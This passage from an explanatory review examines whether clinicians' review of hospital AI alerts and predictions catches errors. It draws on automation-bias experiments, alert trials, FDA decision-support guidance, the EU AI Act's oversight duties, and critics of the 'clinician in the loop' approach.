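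The trial can't show whether declining the alert was unsafe, because the researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric emergencies in either group in the 30 days after the visits. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. The model therefore probably overestimated risk in these clinics, although patients may have gone to other hospitals after an attempt. Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial against usual care. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* describes such a trial of another suicide-risk model, among behavioural health patients in three health systems.

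### What happens after clinicians disagree

Few researchers have followed patients after a clinician overrode a hospital risk model. The closest recent study, which was not a trial, is the preprint *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026). It looked at whether hospital doctors agreed with alerts about patients' risk of death, and which of those patients later died. The doctors' judgment did not meaningfully improve the predictions. Acting only on the alerts they agreed with was about as accurate as raising the alert threshold to 50%, though it identified more of the patients who died.

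That is a poor result for a review that takes up doctors' time. But when doctors agreed with an alert, patients were much more likely to have a recorded discussion about their goals, a palliative care referral or a change in their resuscitation status. Some of this difference would exist without any alert, since doctors are likely to agree with alerts about patients they already think are dying.

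Randomised trials have recorded disagreement or refusal more often than its consequences:

- **Kidney specialists.** ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a programme much like CLOT, in which a model prompted early advice from a specialist. The specialists made 270 recommendations in 121 consultations, but clinicians followed few of them. Kidney injury was about as common as with usual care.
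- **Emergency physicians.** ReachMD reports on MARS-ED, a trial of a score that predicts death. The score matched what physicians expected in 47% of cases. Showing it to them made no detectable difference to admissions, length of stay or use of intensive care, but the trial was too small to judge most clinical outcomes.

Doctors sometimes act on warnings they are free to decline. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. Software read heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome.

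*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a 2026 trial of a large language model that issued a red alert when it found a serious problem in a clinician's notes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts, judging both the advice and the clinicians' decisions. They considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged 716 of the decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. If the trial had measured only whether clinicians agreed at least partly with the advice, those decisions would have looked safe.

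### Raising acceptance without knowing whether it helps

Hospitals can make advice harder to ignore. *System-Wide Thromboprophylaxis Interventions for Hospitalized Patients at Risk of Venous Thromboembolism* describes software that required doctors to assess clot risk at admission and order preventive treatment for anyone at medium or high risk. Doctors could override the requirement for serious bleeding or clotting problems. The share of patients on preventive drugs rose from 60% to 81%.

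According to *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism*, a 2025 study, between 74% and 87% of adult patients at low risk of clots get preventive treatment they probably don't need. Doctors in the study who used a risk model gave less of this treatment. A hospital that judged its doctors by how often they agreed to start heparin could reward overtreatment.

Alerts can also benefit patients in ways that the acceptance rate doesn't reflect. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a randomised trial of 19,785 hospital patients in which doctors received text messages about those at high risk. Patients had 46% fewer clots with the alerts, although the share who got preventive treatment did not rise. Doctors did use mechanical methods more and gave more intensive drug treatment, so they may have improved treatment for patients who would have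 received some anyway.

Vanderbilt has since designed a trial of clot alerts in adults at urban and rural hospitals in Tennessee. The 2025 protocol, *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, replaces the haematologist's call with an alert in the record. Software limits the alerts to high-risk patients who are not already on preventive treatment and have no recorded reason to avoid it. Researchers will judge the alerts by how many patients develop clots.

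## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong model outputs

In the Vanderbilt trials, clinicians rejected most of the advice they received, and the researchers could not say how often the clinicians were right to reject it. Hospitals rarely know at the time which of a model's outputs are wrong. In an experiment, researchers can choose cases with known answers, deliberately make some of the outputs wrong, and count how often clinicians follow the wrong ones.

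### Scattered and systematic errors

A scattered error could happen to any patient. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, for instance, a model might give one patient a falsely high score for a day. A systematic error recurs for the same kind of patient or situation. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the main experiment described below, gives an example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn to associate being female with a lower risk of heart failure. A doctor who reviews the model's output may also tend to miss heart failure in women, and so may accept a low score for a woman who has it.

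Even a doctor without that blind spot would see too few affected patients to notice the pattern. Suppose 30% of a model's alerts are correct for most patients, but only 10% for patients over 80. In two months, a ward doctor responds to five alerts for patients over 80, and all five are false. The chance of this is 59% (0.9⁵) with the fault and 17% (0.7⁵) without it, so five false alarms in a row are only weak evidence of a problem. But if the hospital collected 400 such alerts from all its wards, it would find about 40 correct ones instead of the expected 120, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

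Real models also perform better for some patient groups than for others. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model that predicted deaths within 14 days among 143,049 general medicine patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. Its AUC was 0.87 for patients with infectious diseases, 0.77 for those with cancer, and 0.75 for a group made up mainly of palliative care patients. Finding such gaps requires comparing performance across groups, as the CHARTWatch team did. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, clinicians can recognise an output that plainly contradicts what they see at the bedside, but routine use of the first Epic Sepsis Model did not reveal how poorly it performed overall.

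### A model that was wrong about the same kind of patient

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians could cope with a model's systematic error. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep oxygen or carbon dioxide in the blood at safe levels. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

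For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) had caused the problem. A patient could have more than one of these. The first two cases came without model predictions. The next six came with predictions, from a standard model in three cases and a biased model in the other three. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

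The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, gives the three biases:

- **Pneumonia:** a high score for every patient aged 80 or over.
- **Heart failure:** a high score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- **COPD:** a high score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

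Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the standard model made the predictions for the other two conditions. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation of each prediction, in the form of a heatmap over the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the model.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
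|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, adding one wrong judgment in every nine. That loss was nearly four times the gain from the standard model. The clinicians had the same kinds of information as in the first two cases, which they had judged more accurately without a model.

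The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, as clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. This follows from the design, because all three biases gave patients scores that were too high. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about models that systematically underestimate risk, an error that is harder to catch on a ward.

### Why the heatmaps did not help

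Each clinician saw only three biased cases and so had little chance of spotting the pattern unaided. A good explanation could have revealed it in a single case. In the pneumonia version, the researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, and its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age, rather than the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

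To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the model was using something else, and discard the score. The heatmap showed only which area the model had relied on, not that the model was measuring age or that its score was useless for this patient. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's account that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

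The heatmaps may have helped somewhat. They improved accuracy with the biased model by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A gain of 7.2 points would recover nearly two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The clinicians were also younger than average, with a median age of 34, and people with more technical training might have interpreted the heatmaps better.

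Other research gives little reason to expect explanations to help much. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe mixed results, including some studies in which explanations made people rely on a model even more. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI (Vaccaro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*), in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

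### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues examined whether more experienced clinicians are better at resisting wrong outputs. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories for reporting what a breast image shows and how suspicious it is. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

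| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | All 40 mammograms (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were correct for 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced group would have scored only about one percentage point lower.

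These figures do not measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines any benefit from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and accuracy without suggestions was probably somewhere in between. The scoring also counted a neighbouring category as wrong, even if the patient's treatment would have been the same.

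A later mammography study examined a more dangerous error, in which the AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% in these cases. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The readers seem to have searched less carefully when the AI flagged nothing, and ward staff might do the same with a patient who has no alert.

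### Trained physicians and faulty chatbot advice

Training is another possible defence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got advice without errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the researchers inserted clinically important errors into the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

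NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and that the group offered flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The physicians could ignore ChatGPT, change its answers or not consult it at all, much as a doctor can decline an alert. Because some never consulted it, the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the group average.

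AI-Rx shows that physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of training. It concludes that formal training does not prevent this bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training could still have reduced the harm. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the lower score might be below what the physicians would have achieved alone, or might only mean that they missed out on good advice.

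### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians follow wrong predictions, a hospital could try to avoid showing those predictions. In selective prediction, software hides the outputs it classifies as unreliable, and the clinician decides those cases without them. COMPOSER similarly gives no score for patients unlike those in its training data. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians decide these cases as well as they would if they had no model.

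*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases again involved acute respiratory failure, but the main analysis covered treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (which remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. Each clinician treated three patients without a model and then six with one. In three of those six cases, the model was wrong about at least one condition. Clinicians saw either every prediction or only the reliable ones, with the rest replaced by a message that the model "defers to you".

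| Results for the conditions the model usually got wrong | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got treatment for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who got no treatment for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

**Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the increase in missed treatment.** Overall accuracy was five points higher than with wrong predictions and not significantly different from accuracy without a model. But 42% of patients who needed a treatment did not get it, compared with 31% when clinicians had no model. The researchers warn that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients, so higher overall accuracy could come with worse outcomes.

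Clinicians in this group had to confirm, before continuing, that a withheld prediction meant the patient might or might not have the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. The researchers' other explanation is that the predictions on the screen came to mind more easily. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model shows a high score for heart failure but withholds its score for pneumonia. The clinician may give diuretics, decide that heart failure explains the breathlessness, and never order antibiotics.

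Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed to handle withheld predictions better. Their rate of missed treatment was two percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than when they had no model, compared with 13 points higher for other clinicians. This suggests that people can learn what a withheld prediction means. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study had too few participants to test the difference properly.

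A real system would also be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose, and also withheld a few correct predictions for realism. Software on a ward would not have the diagnosis, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the correct ones. Telling staff that COMPOSER's score was indeterminate might also make them less likely to treat.

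### Warnings about error

Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which people classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased. The disease was fictional, and the answer depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common, so participants could do the task well without help. An AI system gave advice on the first 60 pictures and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants then classified 25 more pictures on their own.

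In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although these rates are equivalent, students who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistake after the AI was removed. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced how often participants repeated the mistake without the AI.

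The third experiment added a group who worked without AI throughout. The warning reduced the errors caused by the biased AI, but people who got both the warning and the AI still made more errors than the group without AI.

It's unclear how well these results apply to clinicians, who know more about their patients than the participants knew about the fictional disease but also face much harder decisions. A warning that appears with every alert might lose its effect, as repeated alerts do. The carry-over matters for hospitals because someone who has absorbed a model's bias can no longer check the model independently. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

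### Recording a judgment first

A reviewer could also record an opinion before seeing the model's output, as the Toronto clinicians did. A doctor who has written "probably not pneumonia" would at least notice that a high score conflicts with her opinion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* recommends forming hypotheses before consulting the system, but describes this idea as untested. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Their accuracy improved. Since every student made a judgment first, the exercise can't show whether doing so protected anyone from bad advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may also stick to it despite a correct alert.

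Hospital alerts also make it hard for reviewers to judge a patient independently of the model, because they are usually responding to the alert. Kaiser's remote nurse opens a record knowing that the score has reached 8%, so she has already seen the most important part of the output. A hospital could avoid this by adding some unflagged patients to her list and hiding which patients were flagged until she had recorded a judgment. She would have more records to read, but she might also find some of the patients the model missed.

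### When clinicians do better with a model

Clinicians do not necessarily benefit from access to an accurate model. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports average scores of 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained by relying on it more, which is the opposite problem to automation bias.

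The results are much better for some narrower tasks. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marked possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

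MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues both involved radiologists reading mammograms with AI, but their results seem to conflict because they tested different things. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong to see what happens when the AI fails. MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, with whatever errors the AI happened to make. Radiologists can be very vulnerable to wrong suggestions and still find more cancers overall with AI, if wrong suggestions are rare enough.

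The two studies by Jabbour and colleagues also used far more wrong predictions than a hospital should tolerate. In the 2023 study, half of the cases shown with a model's predictions used the biased model. If the effects stayed the same at other rates, the 2.9-point gain in accuracy from the unbiased model and the 11.3-point loss from the biased one would cancel out when about one case in five had a biased prediction. At one case in 20, average accuracy would rise by about 2.2 points. But the affected patients would get much worse diagnoses, and a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement.

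### From written cases to wards

Review should work better in real care than it did in these experiments, mainly because the clinician can examine the patient. A doctor who doubts a high pneumonia score can listen to the chest again, repeat a blood test or come back in an hour. In the selective prediction study, clinicians had no way to get more information and typically took about 20 minutes for nine cases. They also had less at stake than they would in real care. Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias.

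Kaiser's remote nurses lack this advantage, so the results should apply more closely to them than to bedside staff. Simulation can partly reproduce bedside conditions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in which physicians examined mannequins in a mock intensive care unit and prescribed treatment for sepsis, with an experimenter playing the nurse. An AI recommended treatments, some of which were unsafe. The physicians could examine the mannequins, but the mannequins could not turn pale or become confused as a patient might.

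Other features of ward work should make review worse. Ward staff deal with interruptions, night shifts and other patients, and they may see hundreds of outputs, while participants in the experiments saw only a few. Staff may stop checking a model that is nearly always right, so a lower error rate could make each remaining error harder to catch. Their own skills may also fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a before-and-after study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

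Reviewers also have less to check a risk model's output against. An X-ray may show that a patient has no pneumonia, but nothing in the record can show that a patient won't deteriorate tomorrow. If a doctor examines a flagged patient and finds nothing wrong, the alarm may be false, or the first signs may not have appeared yet.

Reviewers on a ward also have different expectations, because they know that most alerts are false. In most of the experiments, the model was usually right, and the main danger was following its wrong outputs. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians dismissed most of the false alerts they answered, but also many of the true ones. Ward reviewers may therefore be less likely to follow a wrong alert than these experiments suggest, and more likely to dismiss a correct one.

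## Laws that rely on clinician review, and their critics

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union rely on clinicians to check software's recommendations, even though clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong predictions and clinicians on wards have dismissed many correct alerts. In the United States, some software is exempt from medical device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Neither rule requires anyone to show that the review catches errors.

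### The US exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, list four conditions that the software must meet:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from monitoring equipment.
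- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

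The last condition makes clinician review legally important. It depends on what the developer intends and provides, so software could qualify even if busy clinicians never looked at the explanation.

The FDA explains how it interprets the law in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), developers should describe in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and for which patients it may work less well. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values. This might have exposed the error in Toronto's CHARTWatch, which treated sodium results as missing, because a physician could have compared the warning with the sodium result in the patient's record.

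Software can fail the review condition even when a decision isn't urgent. In one FDA example, the software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers it a device because clinicians can't tell which information it takes from the record, how varied the training patients were, or what most influenced a recommendation.

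### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance in January 2026. Under the old version, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA still reads the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate.

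Developers also seem to have more freedom in how they explain their software. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) interprets the new guidance as accepting a summary of the general approach, even if it doesn't set out the software's logic. This makes it easier for complex models to qualify, but a clinician who knows only the general approach may find it harder to see why a particular patient's score is wrong.

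The FDA still classifies software for time-critical decisions as a device, but its legal reasoning has changed. In 2022, it held that such software failed the condition about recommendations. It now holds that the software fails the condition about review, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to check the basis of the recommendation.

The guidance specifically lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device. It also lists software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. Other examples come in pairs, which show how much depends on urgency:

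| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
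| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

Kaiser's model predicts deterioration in the next 12 hours, so it would probably count as time-critical, even though 12 hours is long enough for two nurses to review each case. Vanderbilt's daily estimate of clot risk is harder to classify. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical".

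The FDA treats urgent software differently because it expects automation bias to be worse when clinicians have no time to consider other information. It therefore already assumes that the chance to review sepsis and deterioration alerts is not enough to justify an exemption. But the FDA can regulate an alert as a device without checking how well clinicians review it. When it cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis product in April 2026, the published accuracy figures were for the model alone.

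### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to give overseers "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep its logs. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

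These duties go beyond the EU's existing rules for medical devices. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software for prostate scans, finds that the Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight, although its rules on safety mechanisms could imply that a device needs an override control.

A hospital model can count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, or because it does a job the Act lists, such as triaging emergency patients. Dennstädt and colleagues expect many diagnostic tools, decision-support systems and triage algorithms to be high-risk. Most sepsis and deterioration alerts would probably be high-risk too, though whether a model is a medical device depends partly on the purpose its manufacturer states. Software that only schedules appointments would not be high-risk.

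In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation if clinicians have the chance to review its recommendations, but not if the decision is urgent. In the EU, review is an additional requirement for software that is already regulated, and it applies even to urgent decisions. An EU hospital will have to arrange effective oversight of a sepsis alert even if its staff have only minutes to respond.

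The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), also in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In an EU-commissioned study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

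### The case for keeping a clinician in charge

Medical Protection (2025), which supports doctors facing legal claims, says a clinician usually supervises the AI, validates its output and signs it off. Supporters argue that the clinician brings professional judgment and knows the patient's circumstances. A doctor may know that a high score reflects a long-standing illness, or that the patient has refused intensive care. The doctor can also stop a harmful recommendation before it reaches the patient. If something goes wrong, the patient can demand an explanation from a licensed professional, who is bound by duties that don't apply to software.

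The Toronto ward study supports part of this argument because clinicians there identified at-risk patients the model missed. Handler's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) summarises a Stanford-Harvard report that found the most consistent benefits when AI supports clinicians rather than replaces them. In a German study, for example, radiologists who could choose to consult an AI system found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms.

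However, the German study compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not, so it can show that AI helps clinicians but not that their review makes AI safer.

*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review by Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), concludes that people and AI working together make fewer medical errors and more accurate diagnoses than either AI or clinicians alone. The review covers work on medical imaging, decision support, patient monitoring, drug discovery and research, drawn from a search of four databases for publications from January 2018 to June 2025.

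The review provides weak support for that conclusion, for several reasons:

- **It left out studies that looked only at fully automated AI.** Evidence on how AI performs without people therefore had to come from studies that also involved people. Studies in which AI worked well alone could be missing.
- **It did not combine the results statistically.** It therefore gives no overall estimate of how much human involvement helps.
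- **It had no standard form for extracting data and no diagram of how studies were selected.** This makes it harder to check whether the researchers gave favourable and unfavourable results equal attention.
- **It included theoretical frameworks as well as experiments.** A framework can explain why review should help, but it can't show that it does.

Olawade and colleagues disclose most of these choices and argue that the studies were too varied for a conventional systematic review. Variety is a good reason not to calculate one average, but researchers can still extract data in a standard way and judge the quality of each study. The review is a useful guide to how hospitals combine people and AI, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether a nurse should check its sepsis alerts.

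Some evidence also contradicts its conclusion. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI alone did better than people with access to the same AI. It adds that these tests do not reflect the full range of clinical practice. An AI system that solves written cases can't, for example, examine a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

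### The critics' case

In a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review of medical AI is more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to a quick approval. The problem is worse in many low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians have very many patients. A safety plan that depends on a clinician always being available could increase the risk there. Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces the viewpoint's summary and some extracts in *Who's really in the loop?*

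They also argue that a single reviewer can't see some of the harms. A model might work badly for people who belong to two groups at once, such as older women, while seeming fair to each group separately. Suppose four groups of equal size have the same number of patients who deteriorate, and the model flags these shares of them:

| Invented example: sensitivity | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
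| Younger patients | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Older patients | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model misses half of the older women who deteriorate but only 30% of the older men. A hospital that compared men with women, and then younger with older patients, would find no difference. It would have to look at age and sex together to find the gap.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) focus on the clinician's position in their *BMJ* article *Clinician in the loop*. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the lump turns out to be cancerous.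 Because the tool's reasoning is opaque, she may be unable to find out why it flagged the lump.

Critics argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have too little time and attention to spare. This approach assumes that doctors can reliably catch errors in complex software while caring for patients.

The criticism about time is convincing for many wards, but hospitals can address the problem by employing dedicated nurses, as Kaiser did. Few can afford to, which supports the critics' claim that good review depends more on the institution than on the individual.

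Clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed most of the alerts they answered, so the claim that reviewers mostly approve whatever the AI recommends fits ward alerts less well. The difference may come from how much work each choice involves. The thyroid doctor has more to do if she disagrees with the AI, while a ward doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert doesn't have to order tests and treatment.

Doctors have good reason to fear being blamed, but nobody seems to know how often hospitals or courts hold the reviewing clinician responsible for a mistake that began with the software. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, included no study that measured accountability or compensation after an AI-related error.

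*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to record their own assessment first did not improve oversight. Its authors caution that the result might differ in realistic settings or with training. They suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better able to detect malfunctions than a busy physician.

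### What the critics would do instead

Abulibdeh and colleagues want institutions to bear more of the liability for AI tools, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful ones. They would also treat AI as one input to a clinical discussion. Making hospitals and developers liable would give them a stronger reason to look for harms across patient groups, but would not by itself provide the data they need.

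Michigan Law reports that Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks clinicians are often unavailable to oversee AI, ineffective at it, or both. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight roles for now. In the long run, he wants regulators to test whether AI is safe enough to work without constant oversight.

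Such a test would at least stop developers from relying on an unmeasured safety check. But a risk model could work without oversight in two ways. If it sends an alert straight to a rapid response team, no clinician reviews the alert first, although someone still examines the patient. Letting software order antibiotics by itself removes both checks and needs much stronger evidence.

### Four conditions for useful review

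Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen accept much of the criticism but think hospitals can make review work if the reviewer has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. They say hospitals should plan for these conditions from the time they buy a system until they retire it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*.

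Studies of real programmes and experiments show what happens when each condition is weak:

| Condition | Where it was weak | What a hospital could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Clinicians saw heatmaps highlighting the wrong part of an X-ray but still relied on the biased model | Share of deliberately wrong outputs that reviewers recognise in a test |
| Time | Vanderbilt's haematologists did not work on the programme at weekends, and many flagged children had no review | Share of alerts reviewed, and minutes spent on each |
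| Authority | A Duke nurse said she would find it hard to tell a doctor she didn't know to start antibiotics | How often the treating team acts on the reviewer's concern |
| Ability to intervene | Duke's nurses sometimes needed an hour or two to reach a busy doctor | Time from the alert to a change in treatment |

A nurse may have enough knowledge and time to review a prediction but lack authority over the final decision. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of newborn discharge, found that staff who noticed or reported a concern did not necessarily control what was decided. A hospital could therefore hold someone responsible for a check without giving them the power to act on what they find.

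The four conditions are plausible, but the commentary does not test whether hospitals that meet them all have better results. The conditions may also be incomplete. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reviewer must be independent as well as competent, which is difficult for someone who has already seen the score.

More fundamentally, all four conditions concern how well someone reviews an output, so meeting them would not help patients who never trigger an alert.

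### What regulators could measure but do not request

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that it is not enough for a safeguard to exist, and that researchers should test whether it protects patients in practice. The US and EU rules mostly ask for the things that make review possible:

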